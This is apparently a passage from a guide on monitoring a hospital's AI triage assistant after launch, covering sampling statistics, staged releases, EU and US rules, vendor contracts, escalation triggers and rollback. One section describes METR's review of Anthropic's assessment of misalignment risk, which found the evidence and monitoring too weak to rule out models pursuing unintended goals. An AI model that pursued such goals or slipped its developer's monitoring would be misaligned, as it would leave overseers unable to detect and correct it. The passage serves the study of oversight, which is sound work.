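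Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that results from the first five months generally matched physicians' judgement. The sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent review. Physicians were still authorising every renewal at that point, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would perform with lighter oversight.

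Sampling can leave errors hidden for a long time. Suppose Nolla's system issued 500 prescriptions a month in its third stage, and 2% of them were wrong. A 10% sample would contain one of the 10 wrong prescriptions on average, and in 36% of months it would contain none. Reviewing the same number of prescriptions in weekly batches wouldn't make the sample more likely to include errors, but reviewers would find some of them up to three weeks earlier.

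A plan that loosens oversight should also state when to tighten it again. A prescribing system could return to requiring approval before each prescription after a serious adverse event, agreement below 95%, a new model, a new drug, a new group of patients, or a sample that nobody reviewed on time. The office says that missing a benchmark stops a pilot from advancing, and it can end an agreement at any time. Returning to the previous stage is a useful step between stopping advancement and ending the agreement, because the company can keep operating while physicians find out what went wrong.

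The rule of three also gives a length for the stricter period. To support an error rate below 1%, physicians need 3 / 0.01 = 300 cases in a row without an error. This is demanding, since a system with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time. Allowing one error would make the test fairer, but the bound would become about 4.7 / n, so physicians would need about 475 cases.

### Introducing a planned change

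When the hospital knows about a change in advance, it can gather most of the evidence before patients depend on the new version. For example, the vendor might retire the model behind the triage assistant, and the hospital would have to move to its successor.

The engineers should start with the sentinel set, which takes minutes to run and exposes major faults. They should run it several times on the new version with the final model, prompt and filter together. Parts that pass separately can fail in combination, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

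The next step is shadow running, in which the new version labels every live message but its labels are hidden from staff, as in the silent run before launch. Staff keep working from the old version's labels, and clinicians read the messages on which the two versions disagree. If the versions disagree on 2% of messages, clinicians have 40 to read each day, which takes about 40 minutes.

Suppose that among about 1,000 urgent messages received over ten days, the new version misses 30 that the old one caught and catches 10 that the old one missed. The net loss is 20 messages, so the catch rate has fallen by two percentage points. If the versions were equally good, the standard deviation of that difference would be about √(30 + 10) = 6.3 messages. The loss is therefore about 3.2 standard deviations, which is strong evidence of a real decline. If the hospital had tested each version on a different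 set of 1,000 urgent messages, the same two-point difference would have been only about 1.9 standard deviations.

Shadow running can't reveal urgent messages that both versions miss, so it measures the change in the catch rate but not the catch rate itself. It also can't show how staff will respond to the new labels. For an agent, engineers have to record the actions the new version proposes without carrying them out. Once the new version proposes a different action from the old one, the rest of the recorded case no longer shows what would have happened next.

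In a staged release, the new version handles a small share of real cases before handling all of them. The hospital could begin with 5% of patients, move to 25%, and then include everyone. It should assign patients at random, because a version tested only at the quietest clinic could look better than it is. *AI Application Operations* recommends setting a threshold for each step in advance but treating it as provisional, because only real use shows whether a system is valuable.

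A small first stage limits the harm while people respond to a problem. If the new version caught only 70% of urgent messages, it would miss 25 extra a day at full traffic and 1.25 extra a day at 5% of traffic. Over a two-day response, that would affect 50 patients at full traffic and 2 or 3 at 5%.

It does much less to limit harm while evidence builds up. If detection requires 100 urgent messages, the new version will miss about 25 extra patients whether those messages arrive in one day or 20. The length of each stage should therefore depend on the number of cases as well as days. Nolla's announcement specifies both for its first stage, which covers 100 patients and lasts at least four weeks.

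Once the new version handles every message, the hospital should repeat the original baseline measurement and record the same details, because the alarm thresholds depend on the result. Suppose the new version catches 97% of urgent messages but wrongly flags 10% of routine ones. A weekly sample of 700 unflagged messages would then contain about 1.2 misses, down from 1.9. If the hospital left the alarm at six misses, false alarms would occur only about once in 600 weeks, but the alarm would be slower to detect a real decline. Five misses would be a better threshold, with a false alarm about every 118 weeks.

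Override rates and reading times again need a later baseline, especially because the rise in false flags from 95 to 190 a day might lead staff to read less carefully.

An unexplained decline doesn't justify a new baseline. The hospital should still compare each new version with both the original release and the previous version.

### Predetermined change control plans

Medical device companies in the United States can agree on some future changes with the regulator in advance. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits along with its application to sell the device. The plan has three parts:

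- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the data, the pass marks and how users will learn of each change
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. The maker of a tool that detects pneumonia on X-rays could retrain it on newer images or extend it to another brand of scanner, if the plan covered those changes. Extending the tool to detect cancer would require a new submission because it would change the intended use. The maker also could not release a retrained version under the plan if it failed the protocol's tests.

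The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, but its broader guidance on managing such devices over their lifetime, published in January 2025, is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency intends to finalise the broader document and draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

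These plans suit changes that the manufacturer controls. A company whose product runs on another firm's language model can specify how it will test the next version but can hardly describe in advance how that version will behave.

The hospital could borrow the format for the triage assistant even if the law doesn't require it. Engineers might be allowed to reword the prompt if the sentinel results stay within their normal variation. They could move to a newer release of the same model if a ten-day shadow run shows a net loss of no more than 10 urgent messages in 1,000 and the catch rate stays above the minimum during a staged release. The clinical governance board would have to decide whether to add a language, because neither the sentinel set nor the shadow run would contain enough messages in that language. Letting the tool reply to patients would be a new use, so the hospital would have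 to start again with the list of harms.

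## Who must monitor: legal duties, internal owners and outside checks

European Union law will soon require both providers and deployers of many AI systems to monitor them, so a hospital may have to monitor its triage assistant even though this takes clinicians' time every day. But the law leaves nearly all the detail to the organisations, so a hospital could comply and still have nobody who notices when the tool starts missing patients.

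### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit assessment. Others are part of products, such as medical devices, that already have their own safety laws and come under Annex I.

*Article 72* of the Act, published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires providers of high-risk systems to actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Providers must base this monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. The monitoring should be proportionate to the risks and, where relevant, cover how the system interacts with other AI systems.

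The Act originally required the Commission to issue a binding template for these plans by February 2026. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, instead requires guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027. The amendment also delayed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to countries being slow to set up national authorities. If the Commission publishes the template on the due date, providers of stand-alone systems will have three months to use it before their main duties apply.

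The starting date for Article 72 is less clear. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes a postponement of duties in Chapter III, but Article 72 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the duty to monitor may already apply. It would require little, though, because its purpose is to check that a system still meets Chapter III's requirements, which don't apply yet.

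The triage assistant could fall into either group. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, and software that counts as a medical device comes under the product rules. A European hospital would need legal advice on which date applies.

The hospital would probably also count as the provider of the triage assistant, and would then have to write the Article 72 plan itself. The Act's definition of a provider, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, covers any body that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. The vendor developed the language model, but the hospital wrote the prompt, connected the patient records and put the assistant into use.

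Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's operation, and tell the provider and the authorities about risks, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a guide by the law firm Steptoe, adds that deployers must assign oversight to competent people, support them, and suspend the system if it presents a risk. Deployers monitor on the basis of the provider's instructions, so vague instructions leave it unclear what they must monitor.

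Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* quotes the text. The vendor's record of which model version answered each message is not under the hospital's control. Keeping logs for six months is also not enough to investigate a slow decline. If the catch rate fell by 0.1 percentage points each week, it would still be 92.4% after six months, above the hospital's minimum of 92%. By the time it fell below the minimum, the hospital could already have deleted the logs from when the decline began.

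Some organisations can rely on rules they already follow. Banks and other financial institutions meet Article 26's monitoring duty by complying with EU financial law on internal governance. A medical device manufacturer that already has a monitoring plan can add the Act's requirements to it, as long as the combined plan is equally protective.

### How much the rules specify

Neither article specifies all four parts of a monitoring plan. Utah's acne-prescribing pilot with Nolla Health, as the company describes it, comes much closer to doing so.

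| Rule | Metrics | Cadence | Owner | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 72, for providers | Data on performance and compliance, with no metric named | Throughout the system's life, with no interval | The provider, with no role named | None, though other articles cover serious incidents |
| Article 26, for deployers | Depends on the provider's instructions | No interval | Competent people chosen by the deployer | A risk, after which the deployer must suspend use |
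| Utah's pilot with Nolla | Agreement with physicians and serious adverse events | At least weekly in the second stage, then monthly | Physicians, with the state approving each new stage | Agreement below 95% or a serious adverse event stops the pilot from advancing |

Utah could be specific because its agreement covers one company's product. The AI Act covers credit scoring, exam grading and X-ray software, so any single error limit would be wrong for most of them. That is a good reason to leave the numbers out of the law, but somebody still has to choose them. The Commission's template may narrow the choice.

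A hospital can have a legal duty without anyone there knowing whose job it is to carry it out. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls this an "accountability vacuum" and distinguishes legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. For example, a court might hold a hospital liable for a missed patient even though the hospital never told any employee to check for missed patients.

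In the United States, manufacturers of AI medical devices are still waiting for the FDA to finalise its January 2025 draft guidance. Taylor reports that the agency took comments on its list of priorities until 30 November 2026. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to focus its post-release oversight on higher-risk devices, according to 24x7, a trade magazine. The association also warned that rural hospitals and those serving poorer patients may lack the resources to meet new requirements.

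Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. Those that sign the EU's code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act give the EU's AI Office a framework describing how they manage severe risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. This gives developers a reason to make vague promises, such as to "consider" pausing a release, because they are hard to break.

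### What AI developers have committed to

The survey of eleven developers by Sidhu and colleagues recorded which monitoring practices each company's published framework explicitly includes.

| Practice | Developers with an explicit commitment, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Paying outsiders who find flaws (bug bounties) | 8 |
| Monitoring users | 7 |
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 |
| Monitoring the model's outputs | 6 |
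| Deliberate attempts to make the system fail (red teaming) | 5 |
| Routes for staff to escalate concerns or blow the whistle | 4 |
| Tracing an output back to the model that produced it | 2 |

Microsoft and NVIDIA were the two companies that committed to tracing outputs. Meta's framework had no explicit commitment in any of these categories.

Sidhu and colleagues used only public documents, which they caution don't reflect everything a company does. For example, they mark OpenAI's output monitoring as "ambiguous", but Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have described measuring misbehaviour in live traffic. The survey also doesn't record whether a developer tells customers before it changes a model, which is what the hospital most needs to know.

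Stelling and colleagues examined twelve frameworks in more depth, scoring each against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. It was often unclear who could veto a decision.

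A low score does not prove that a company manages risk badly. The researchers scored written commitments, some of their judgements were subjective, and the frameworks concern catastrophic risks such as AI-enabled biological weapons. Companies may also have revised their frameworks since. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% in governance. Some companies have already committed to naming an owner or bringing in auditors, so their competitors could do the same without waiting for new research.

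### Who watches clinical AI after launch

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch.

Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" at launch is stronger than this evidence supports. A paper about building a tool may end before routine use begins, so some projects may have had oversight that nobody wrote about. The sample is also small. Even if the 12 had been chosen at random, finding none with formal oversight would be compatible with up to 22% of all projects having it.

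There are exceptions. Stanford's monitoring plans name a responsible person for each metric. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an agent inside a patient-record system whose operators combine live feedback from clinicians with technical monitoring, controlled experiments and cost tracking. However, the paper says working examples of such governance are rare.

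Active monitoring can also leave out quality. The same paper describes a trial of AI scribes that covered 8,527 patient visits and measured documentation time and clinicians' burnout, but not the accuracy of the notes. A second trial, with 238 physicians, recorded occasional inaccuracies but had no systematic way to assess them. A manager who bought a scribe to save time, and is the only person monitoring it, will probably measure time saved rather than the quality of the notes.

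### Naming the owners

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would include a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a condition for intervening, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

Each metric should have one owner. If two people share the catch rate, each can assume that the other has looked at this week's figure. One person can own several metrics, as in this division for the triage assistant:

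| Metrics | Owner | Deputy | What the owner can do without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, overall and for each group | Senior physician in patient safety | Another physician | Have clinicians review more messages |
| False flags and overruled flags | Nurse manager | Senior nurse on another team | Retrain staff or reduce their load |
| Refusals, unreadable replies and messages without a label | Engineer on call | Next engineer on the rota | Send the affected messages to staff |
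| Mix of incoming messages | Data analyst | Second analyst | Order an extra labelled sample |
| Time from flag to first reading | Manager of the message team | Shift leader | Move staff between shifts |
| Emergency visits and complaints | Patient safety officer | Complaints manager | Open a review of a case |

The plan should list names and phone numbers beside these roles, and a manager should update them whenever someone leaves. The physician who owns the catch rate should not report to the head of the triage project, who may want the figure to look good.

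The deputy must be able to do the physician's monitoring work. If the physician took two weeks' holiday, nobody reviewed the sample, and the catch rate fell to 90% on the first day, the tool would miss 70 extra urgent messages before reviews resumed. That is above the hospital's limit of 50 for one fault.

Owners also need a budget. For the triage assistant, a weekly budget might look like this:

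| Task | Hours per week |
|---|---|
| Clinicians read 700 unflagged messages at a minute each | 11.7 |
| A second clinician checks a fifth of them | 2.3 |
| Clinicians reread 100 flagged messages | 1.7 |
| An engineer maintains the logs and sentinel set | 4 |
| Three owners meet for an hour | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

That is about 60% of a full-time post. A finance director who halved the main sample to 350 messages would save seven hours a week, including the second clinician's checks. If the alarm were reset to four misses to keep the rate of false alarms similar, detecting a fall to 90% would take an average of 7.7 weeks instead of 5.2. The tool would miss about 88 more urgent messages before each such fall was detected. Whoever cuts the monitoring budget should also have to sign off on the expected increase in missed messages.

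### Authority to stop the system

Someone outside the product team should be able to switch off the triage assistant. Without the assistant, staff would have to read all 2,000 daily messages promptly, which takes more than 33 hours of staff time at a minute each. The product team will have good reasons to ask for one more day of analysis, and their reputations may depend on the tool's success. But if the catch rate has fallen to 70%, each day of delay means another 25 missed urgent messages.

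Marcus Schabacker, who runs ECRI, a US healthcare safety nonprofit, has urged hospitals to decide who has this authority before introducing a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes three decisions: overriding the system immediately, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back into use. A different person could make each one. Any nurse should be able to override a label. The medical manager on call, who works outside the product team, could suspend the tool at any hour. Restarting it is less urgent, so the hospital can require that manager to review new test results first.

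A manager outside the product team understands the tool less well than the engineers and may stop it needlessly. The triggers in the plan limit this risk, because the engineers help to write them in advance and the manager only has to apply them. A needless stop also takes up a known amount of staff time, whereas nobody can say in advance how much harm a missed emergency will do. A small clinic with nobody outside the product team could give the authority to stop the tool to a board member or a doctor at a partner clinic.

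### What the vendor and the hospital each miss

Vendors and hospitals each have information the other needs. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends that developers track drift and technical stability while healthcare organisations check safety in clinical work. It also warns that separate data stores may make it hard to divide the work this way.

| Change or event | Can the vendor see it? | Can the hospital see it? |
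|---|---|---|
| New model version or safety filter | Yes | Only if the vendor announces it or tests reveal it |
| Fault on some of the vendor's servers | Sometimes, after an investigation | Only through its effects |
| Similar complaints from other customers | Yes | No |
| New clinic or new clinical guidance | No | Yes |
| Whether a message was truly urgent | No | Yes, if a clinician reads it |
| A nurse overruling a flag | Not unless the hospital shares its records | Yes |
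| A patient going to another hospital's emergency department | No | Often not |

Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of harm can also be spread across cloud companies and the makers of connected software, but they leave open how these organisations should share responsibility for monitoring.

Pooling hospitals' results would reveal some faults much sooner. Suppose ten hospitals like this one use the same tool, each reviews 700 unflagged messages a week, and a vendor update cuts the catch rate to 90% at all of them. A single hospital using the six-miss rule would have a 19% chance of an alarm in the first week. If the hospitals pooled their counts and set the alarm at 30 misses, that chance would rise to 93%, with about the same rate of false alarms.

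Pooling makes a local problem harder to see. If the catch rate fell to 90% at only one of the ten hospitals, the pooled alarm would have about a 4% chance of going off each week. Each hospital would still need its own count.

### Contract terms that close the gap

A hospital has the most influence over a vendor before it signs the contract. *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation*, from the Agency for Clinical Innovation in the New South Wales health service, Australia, recommends specifying the monitoring responsibilities of clinicians, vendors, and procurement, legal and financial staff. The purchasing team needs to know what the clinicians will measure because it has to get the data that the vendor must supply.

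| Contract term | What the hospital could ask for |
|---|---|
| Notice of changes | 60 days' warning of a new model version, and a dated notice of any change to the safety filter |
| Overlap between versions | Both versions available throughout the notice period |
| Notice of faults | A message within 24 hours of the vendor confirming a fault, with the affected dates |
| Logs | The model version and time for every request, for at least two years |
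| Access for testing | Permission to run the sentinel set every night through the same servers as patients' messages |
| Evidence of performance | Results for separate groups of patients, with the number of cases in each |
| Patient data | A ban on using messages or test cases for training |

The 60-day notice period is based on the time it takes to introduce a new version. A ten-day shadow run comes first. Collecting 100 urgent messages then takes 20 days at 5% of traffic and another 4 days at 25%, for a total of 34 days even if nothing goes wrong. With only 30 days' notice, the hospital would have to skip a stage or switch before it had finished testing.

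The sentinel set adds 400 messages a night, equal to a fifth of the patients' daily traffic, so the contract should state what they cost and confirm that the vendor won't block them as automated abuse. It should also forbid the vendor from giving test traffic special treatment, because the results would then be a poor measure of the service patients receive.

The hospital should ask for evidence of performance even if a regulator has approved the product. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cautions that regulatory documents and vendors' figures may not include enough information about subgroups, local calibration or use in real clinical work. Schabacker wants suppliers to provide disclosures similar to nutrition labels. A label could tell the hospital, for example, that the vendor had never tested the tool on messages from patients' relatives.

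Vendors have reasonable objections to some of these terms. A detailed account of a new safety filter could help people evade it, and an urgent security fix can't wait 60 days. The vendor could give the date of a filter change without explaining how the filter works, and the hospital would still know when to rerun its tests. For urgent fixes, the vendor could give notice afterwards.

A single hospital group may also have too little bargaining power to obtain all this from a large AI company. It could buy jointly with other hospitals or choose a vendor that already offers version records. If it has to give something up, it should keep the right to test, because a nightly test can detect faults that the vendor doesn't yet know about and so can't report. Anthropic's engineers took more than a month to find the causes of the server faults in 2025.

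### The FDA's contract with ECRI

The FDA has begun to pay for monitoring that no single hospital or manufacturer could do. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the agency had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI-enabled medical devices perform in real use. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that a group of US hospitals will take part and that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data, then publish interactive dashboards and independent evaluations. Yesil also reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices.

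Yesil describes the project as a nationwide system that will monitor devices in real time. Schabacker gave a more modest description of the contract on 18 November, saying it involved developing a framework with hospitals for measuring performance over time. He gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals. The early work will probably be closer to Schabacker's description.

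Hospitals can join until March 2027. If the 12 months of data collection start after that, results will arrive in spring 2028 at the earliest. The hospitals that volunteer may have more staff and better data than most, so a device that does well there could do worse in the rural hospitals the American Hospital Association is worried about. ECRI could reduce this problem by recruiting some rural hospitals and paying for their reviewers' time.

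The project covers devices that the FDA has authorised, so it would probably not include a tool that a hospital built on a general-purpose language model. The hospital can still use the problem-reporting network run by ECRI, which now asks clinicians and health systems to report any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error. ECRI investigates the reports and shares its findings with whoever submitted them. These reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to measure, but hospitals can't use them to calculate an error rate because no one knows how many cases went unreported or how many went well.

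### Assessors inside AI companies

Outside organisations have recently gained more access to the leading AI developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended goals. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It placed less weight on the company's safeguards and training.

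METR was much more critical of the evidence. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

The two companies have since set out formal terms for such access in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

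| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

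Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Their access is similar, but METR is at Anthropic by agreement, while a bank examiner has legal powers and the bank can't end the arrangement because it dislikes the findings.

Redactions can also remove much of a report's evidence without changing its conclusion. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check the evidence themselves.

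These reviews concern severe risks from the most capable models, so a favourable one would not show whether the vendor's model recognises a heart attack in a patient's message. To check that, the hospital could invite clinicians from another hospital group to review the triage assistant's records for a few days each year. They would also check that the weekly reviews took place, that the owners acted on alarms, and that nobody had quietly raised a threshold. The agreement should let them see unedited messages under the same confidentiality rules as staff and send their report to the board without the product team's approval. It should restrict redactions to patients' details.

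## From alarm to action: escalation, rollback and reporting

An alarm protects patients only if somebody acts on it in time. If the triage assistant's catch rate fell to 70% and its owners spent a week arguing about the evidence, an extra 175 urgent messages would wait in the routine queue. The owners can have most of that argument in advance, when they write the triggers.

### The parts of a trigger

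A usable trigger has six parts: a condition, the evidence needed to confirm it, a responsible person, an action, a time limit, and a default in case nobody responds. The instruction "investigate significant degradation" on its own leaves the condition and the action incomplete and omits the other four parts. One owner might consider five misses in a week significant, while another might wait for ten.

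| Part | Vague trigger | Usable trigger for the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | "Significant degradation" | Six or more misses among the week's 700 reviewed messages |
| Evidence | None | A second clinician agrees, the same day, that at least six were urgent |
| Person | None | The senior physician in patient safety, or the deputy |
| Action | "Investigate" | Return to the previous version if the model or prompt changed in the past five weeks. Otherwise, have clinicians read 1,000 more unflagged messages |
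| Time limit | None | 24 hours from the alarm |
| Default | None | Software puts the 1,000 messages in the reviewers' queue and alerts the medical manager on call |

The five weeks match the average time the six-miss rule takes to detect a fall to 90%. The extra reading takes about 17 hours. If the tool still catches 95% of urgent messages, the 1,000 messages will contain about 2.8 misses on average, or 5.5 if it catches 90%. With one serious fall every two years, about 40% of six-miss alarms are real. Finding five or more misses in the second sample raises the probability that an alarm is real to about 75%, and finding fewer lowers it to about 22%.

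The person named in a trigger needs the means to act on it, not just the responsibility. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but can't do so. A physician who needs the product team's permission to roll back is the wrong person to name in the trigger.

The default action when nobody responds to an alarm matters most at night and on holidays. Software should be able to start it, because the next person on the contact list may be away too. The action should also be limited enough that one unanswered phone call doesn't shut down a working tool.

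### Four levels of response

Sidhu and colleagues point out that no standard system exists for classifying AI incidents. The hospital therefore has to define its own severity levels, and four are enough for the triage assistant.

| Level | Example of a condition | Action | Person | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Investigate | Six misses in the weekly sample, with no recent change | Read 1,000 more unflagged messages | Senior physician | 24 hours |
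| 2. Restrict use | Catch rate for one group of patients below its minimum | Staff read every message from that group | Senior physician | 24 hours |
| 3. Roll back | After a change, the tool catches fewer than 184 of the sentinel set's 200 urgent messages in two runs in a row | Return to the previous version | Engineer on call | 4 hours |
| 4. Switch off | 200 messages in a row without a flag | Staff read every message | Medical manager on call | 30 minutes |

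Problems can skip levels. A tool that stops flagging messages goes straight to level 4, and if the manager doesn't respond within 30 minutes, software should send every message to staff unsorted.

For an agent, restricting use can mean removing a permission. A bank could let its payment agent prepare transfers but require an employee to send them.

Engineers should test how long a rollback takes before they promise to complete one within four hours. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to return ChatGPT to its previous version in April 2025.

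### Deciding before the evidence is complete

The hospital will often have to choose between a needless pause and a harmful delay. It can compare the two over one day. Responding is worthwhile when

p × m × v > c, or p > c / (m × v)

where

- p is the probability that the fault is real and the response would fix it
- m is the number of extra urgent messages the tool misses per day if the fault is real
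- v is the number of staff hours the hospital would spend to prevent one miss
- c is the number of staff hours the response takes.

Suppose the hospital would spend 5 hours of staff time to prevent one miss. A rollback takes 4 hours, and reading every message takes 33 hours a day. Assume that staff reading every message would catch 95% of the urgent ones, the same share the tool caught at release.

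| Possible fault | Extra misses per day | Roll back if the probability exceeds | Switch off if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate falls to 90% | 5 | 16% | Not worthwhile even if certain |
| Catch rate falls to 70% | 25 | 3% | 27% |
| Tool labels every message routine | 95 | 0.8% | 7% |

Rolling back takes so little effort that fairly weak evidence justifies it. That is why six misses trigger an immediate rollback if the model or prompt has changed recently.

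The probability that the catch rate has fallen depends partly on whether anything is known to have changed. Suppose that on the day after a vendor update, reviewers find two misses among 100 unflagged messages. Two misses are about nine times as likely at a catch rate of 70% as at 95%. If the hospital had given the update a 5% chance of lowering the rate from 95% to 70%, the misses raise that chance to about 32%, which is high enough to justify switching the tool off if no earlier version is available. On a day with no known change, the hospital might start from a probability of 0.1%, and the same two misses would raise it only to 0.9%, which is too low even for a rollback.

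The weakest part of this calculation is v, which is a judgement about how much a missed patient matters. A hospital that would spend only 2 hours to prevent a miss would need to be 67% sure, rather than 27%, that a tool was catching only 70% of patients before switching it off. Managers should therefore choose v when they write the plan.

It is sometimes better to wait briefly for stronger evidence. At a catch rate of 70%, an hour's delay means about one more missed message. The sentinel set takes minutes to run, so the engineer should usually run it before anyone switches the tool off.

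### Whether staff can take over

Reading every message would take five people nearly seven hours each. The messages also arrive unevenly. If 400 came in the busiest hour, five readers would get through only 300 of them in that hour.

A hospital without enough staff to read every message can do more harm by switching off a faulty tool than by leaving it on. Suppose staff can spare 12 hours a day, enough to read 720 messages, and they recognise every urgent message they read. Suppose also that the share of urgent messages the tool catches has fallen to 70%.

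| What the hospital does | Urgent messages left waiting per day |
|---|---|
| Switches the tool off and reads 720 messages in order of arrival | 64 |
| Leaves the tool on and reads only its 165 flagged messages | 30 |
| Leaves the tool on, reads the 165 flagged messages, then 555 others | 21 |

The hospital should therefore write down how many staff hours it can provide on weekdays and at weekends, and set its level 4 triggers to match. It could also borrow readers from other departments or have the patients' app ask anyone with urgent symptoms to phone.

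### When rollback is impossible or does not help

The vendor may have retired the previous version, or that version may have a security flaw that the update fixed. In either case, the hospital has to restrict the tool or switch it off until engineers repair the current version.

Rollback also fails when the cause is outside the software. After the drug warning in the earlier example, the previous version would mislabel messages about mild rashes just as the current one does. Staff could read all messages that mention rashes while engineers add the warning to the prompt and test it. A server fault at the vendor would also affect the old version if it ran on the same machines.

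Agents are harder to roll back because reinstalling an earlier version doesn't undo actions they have already taken, such as making a payment or sending an email. The plan should list a way to reverse each type of action, such as restoring a deleted file from a backup, and require approval before any action that can't be reversed. If the agent stores memories, engineers also need to restore a copy of its memory from before the fault, or the old version will keep using whatever the faulty one stored.

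### Keeping evidence and correcting past outputs

Engineers should save a copy of the faulty system before they repair it. For the triage assistant, they should keep the affected messages and labels, the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents and the server logs. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend preserving organisational records, such as approvals, design changes and the channels staff used to raise concerns. These records can show, for example, that a manager approved an update before the test results arrived. Sidhu and colleagues caution that agents' existing memory systems may not be good enough to trace what happened, so an agent's actions need a separate log.

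Fixing the tool does not help patients whose messages it has already mislabelled. If the catch rate had been 90% for five weeks, the tool would have missed 350 urgent messages among about 63,500 unflagged ones. Reading all the unflagged messages would take more than 1,000 hours.

It is much faster to run the old messages through the restored version and read only those that it newly flags. Suppose it newly flags 20 of each day's unflagged messages, 5 of them urgent. Clinicians would read 700 messages in about 12 hours and find 175 missed patients. They should begin with the most recent messages, since those patients are most likely to still be waiting. They would not find the other 175 missed patients, because both versions miss them.

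Clinicians should then contact the patients they find and correct their records. Engineers should remove the wrong labels from any data they plan to use for testing or training.

### Conditions for restarting

Before the tool comes back into use, engineers should have found the cause, shown that the repair removes it, and checked that the repaired tool passes the sentinel set. The medical manager then needs evidence from current messages. Collecting it takes little extra work while the tool is switched off, because staff are already reading every message. The repaired tool can label the same messages in the background, as in the silent run before launch.

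Suppose the hospital requires the whole 95% confidence interval for the catch rate to lie above the 92% minimum. With 400 urgent messages in four days, the tool would have to catch at least 379 to pass. A tool with a true catch rate of 95% would pass only about 65% of the time. After ten days and 1,000 urgent messages, it would pass about 97% of the time, but the six extra days would take 200 hours of reading. A hospital that is short of readers could restart the tool after four days if the result is close, provided staff read twice the usual sample for the next month.

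If engineers never find the cause, the fault may come back. The manager could still allow a restart with a small share of patients, as for a new version, and a lower alarm threshold.

### Reporting deadlines

A legal deadline for reporting an incident is separate from the hospital's own time limits. It still applies after the tool is rolled back, and it can pass long before anyone knows the cause of the incident.

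Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues give the Article 73 reporting deadlines as 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the rest. Each deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

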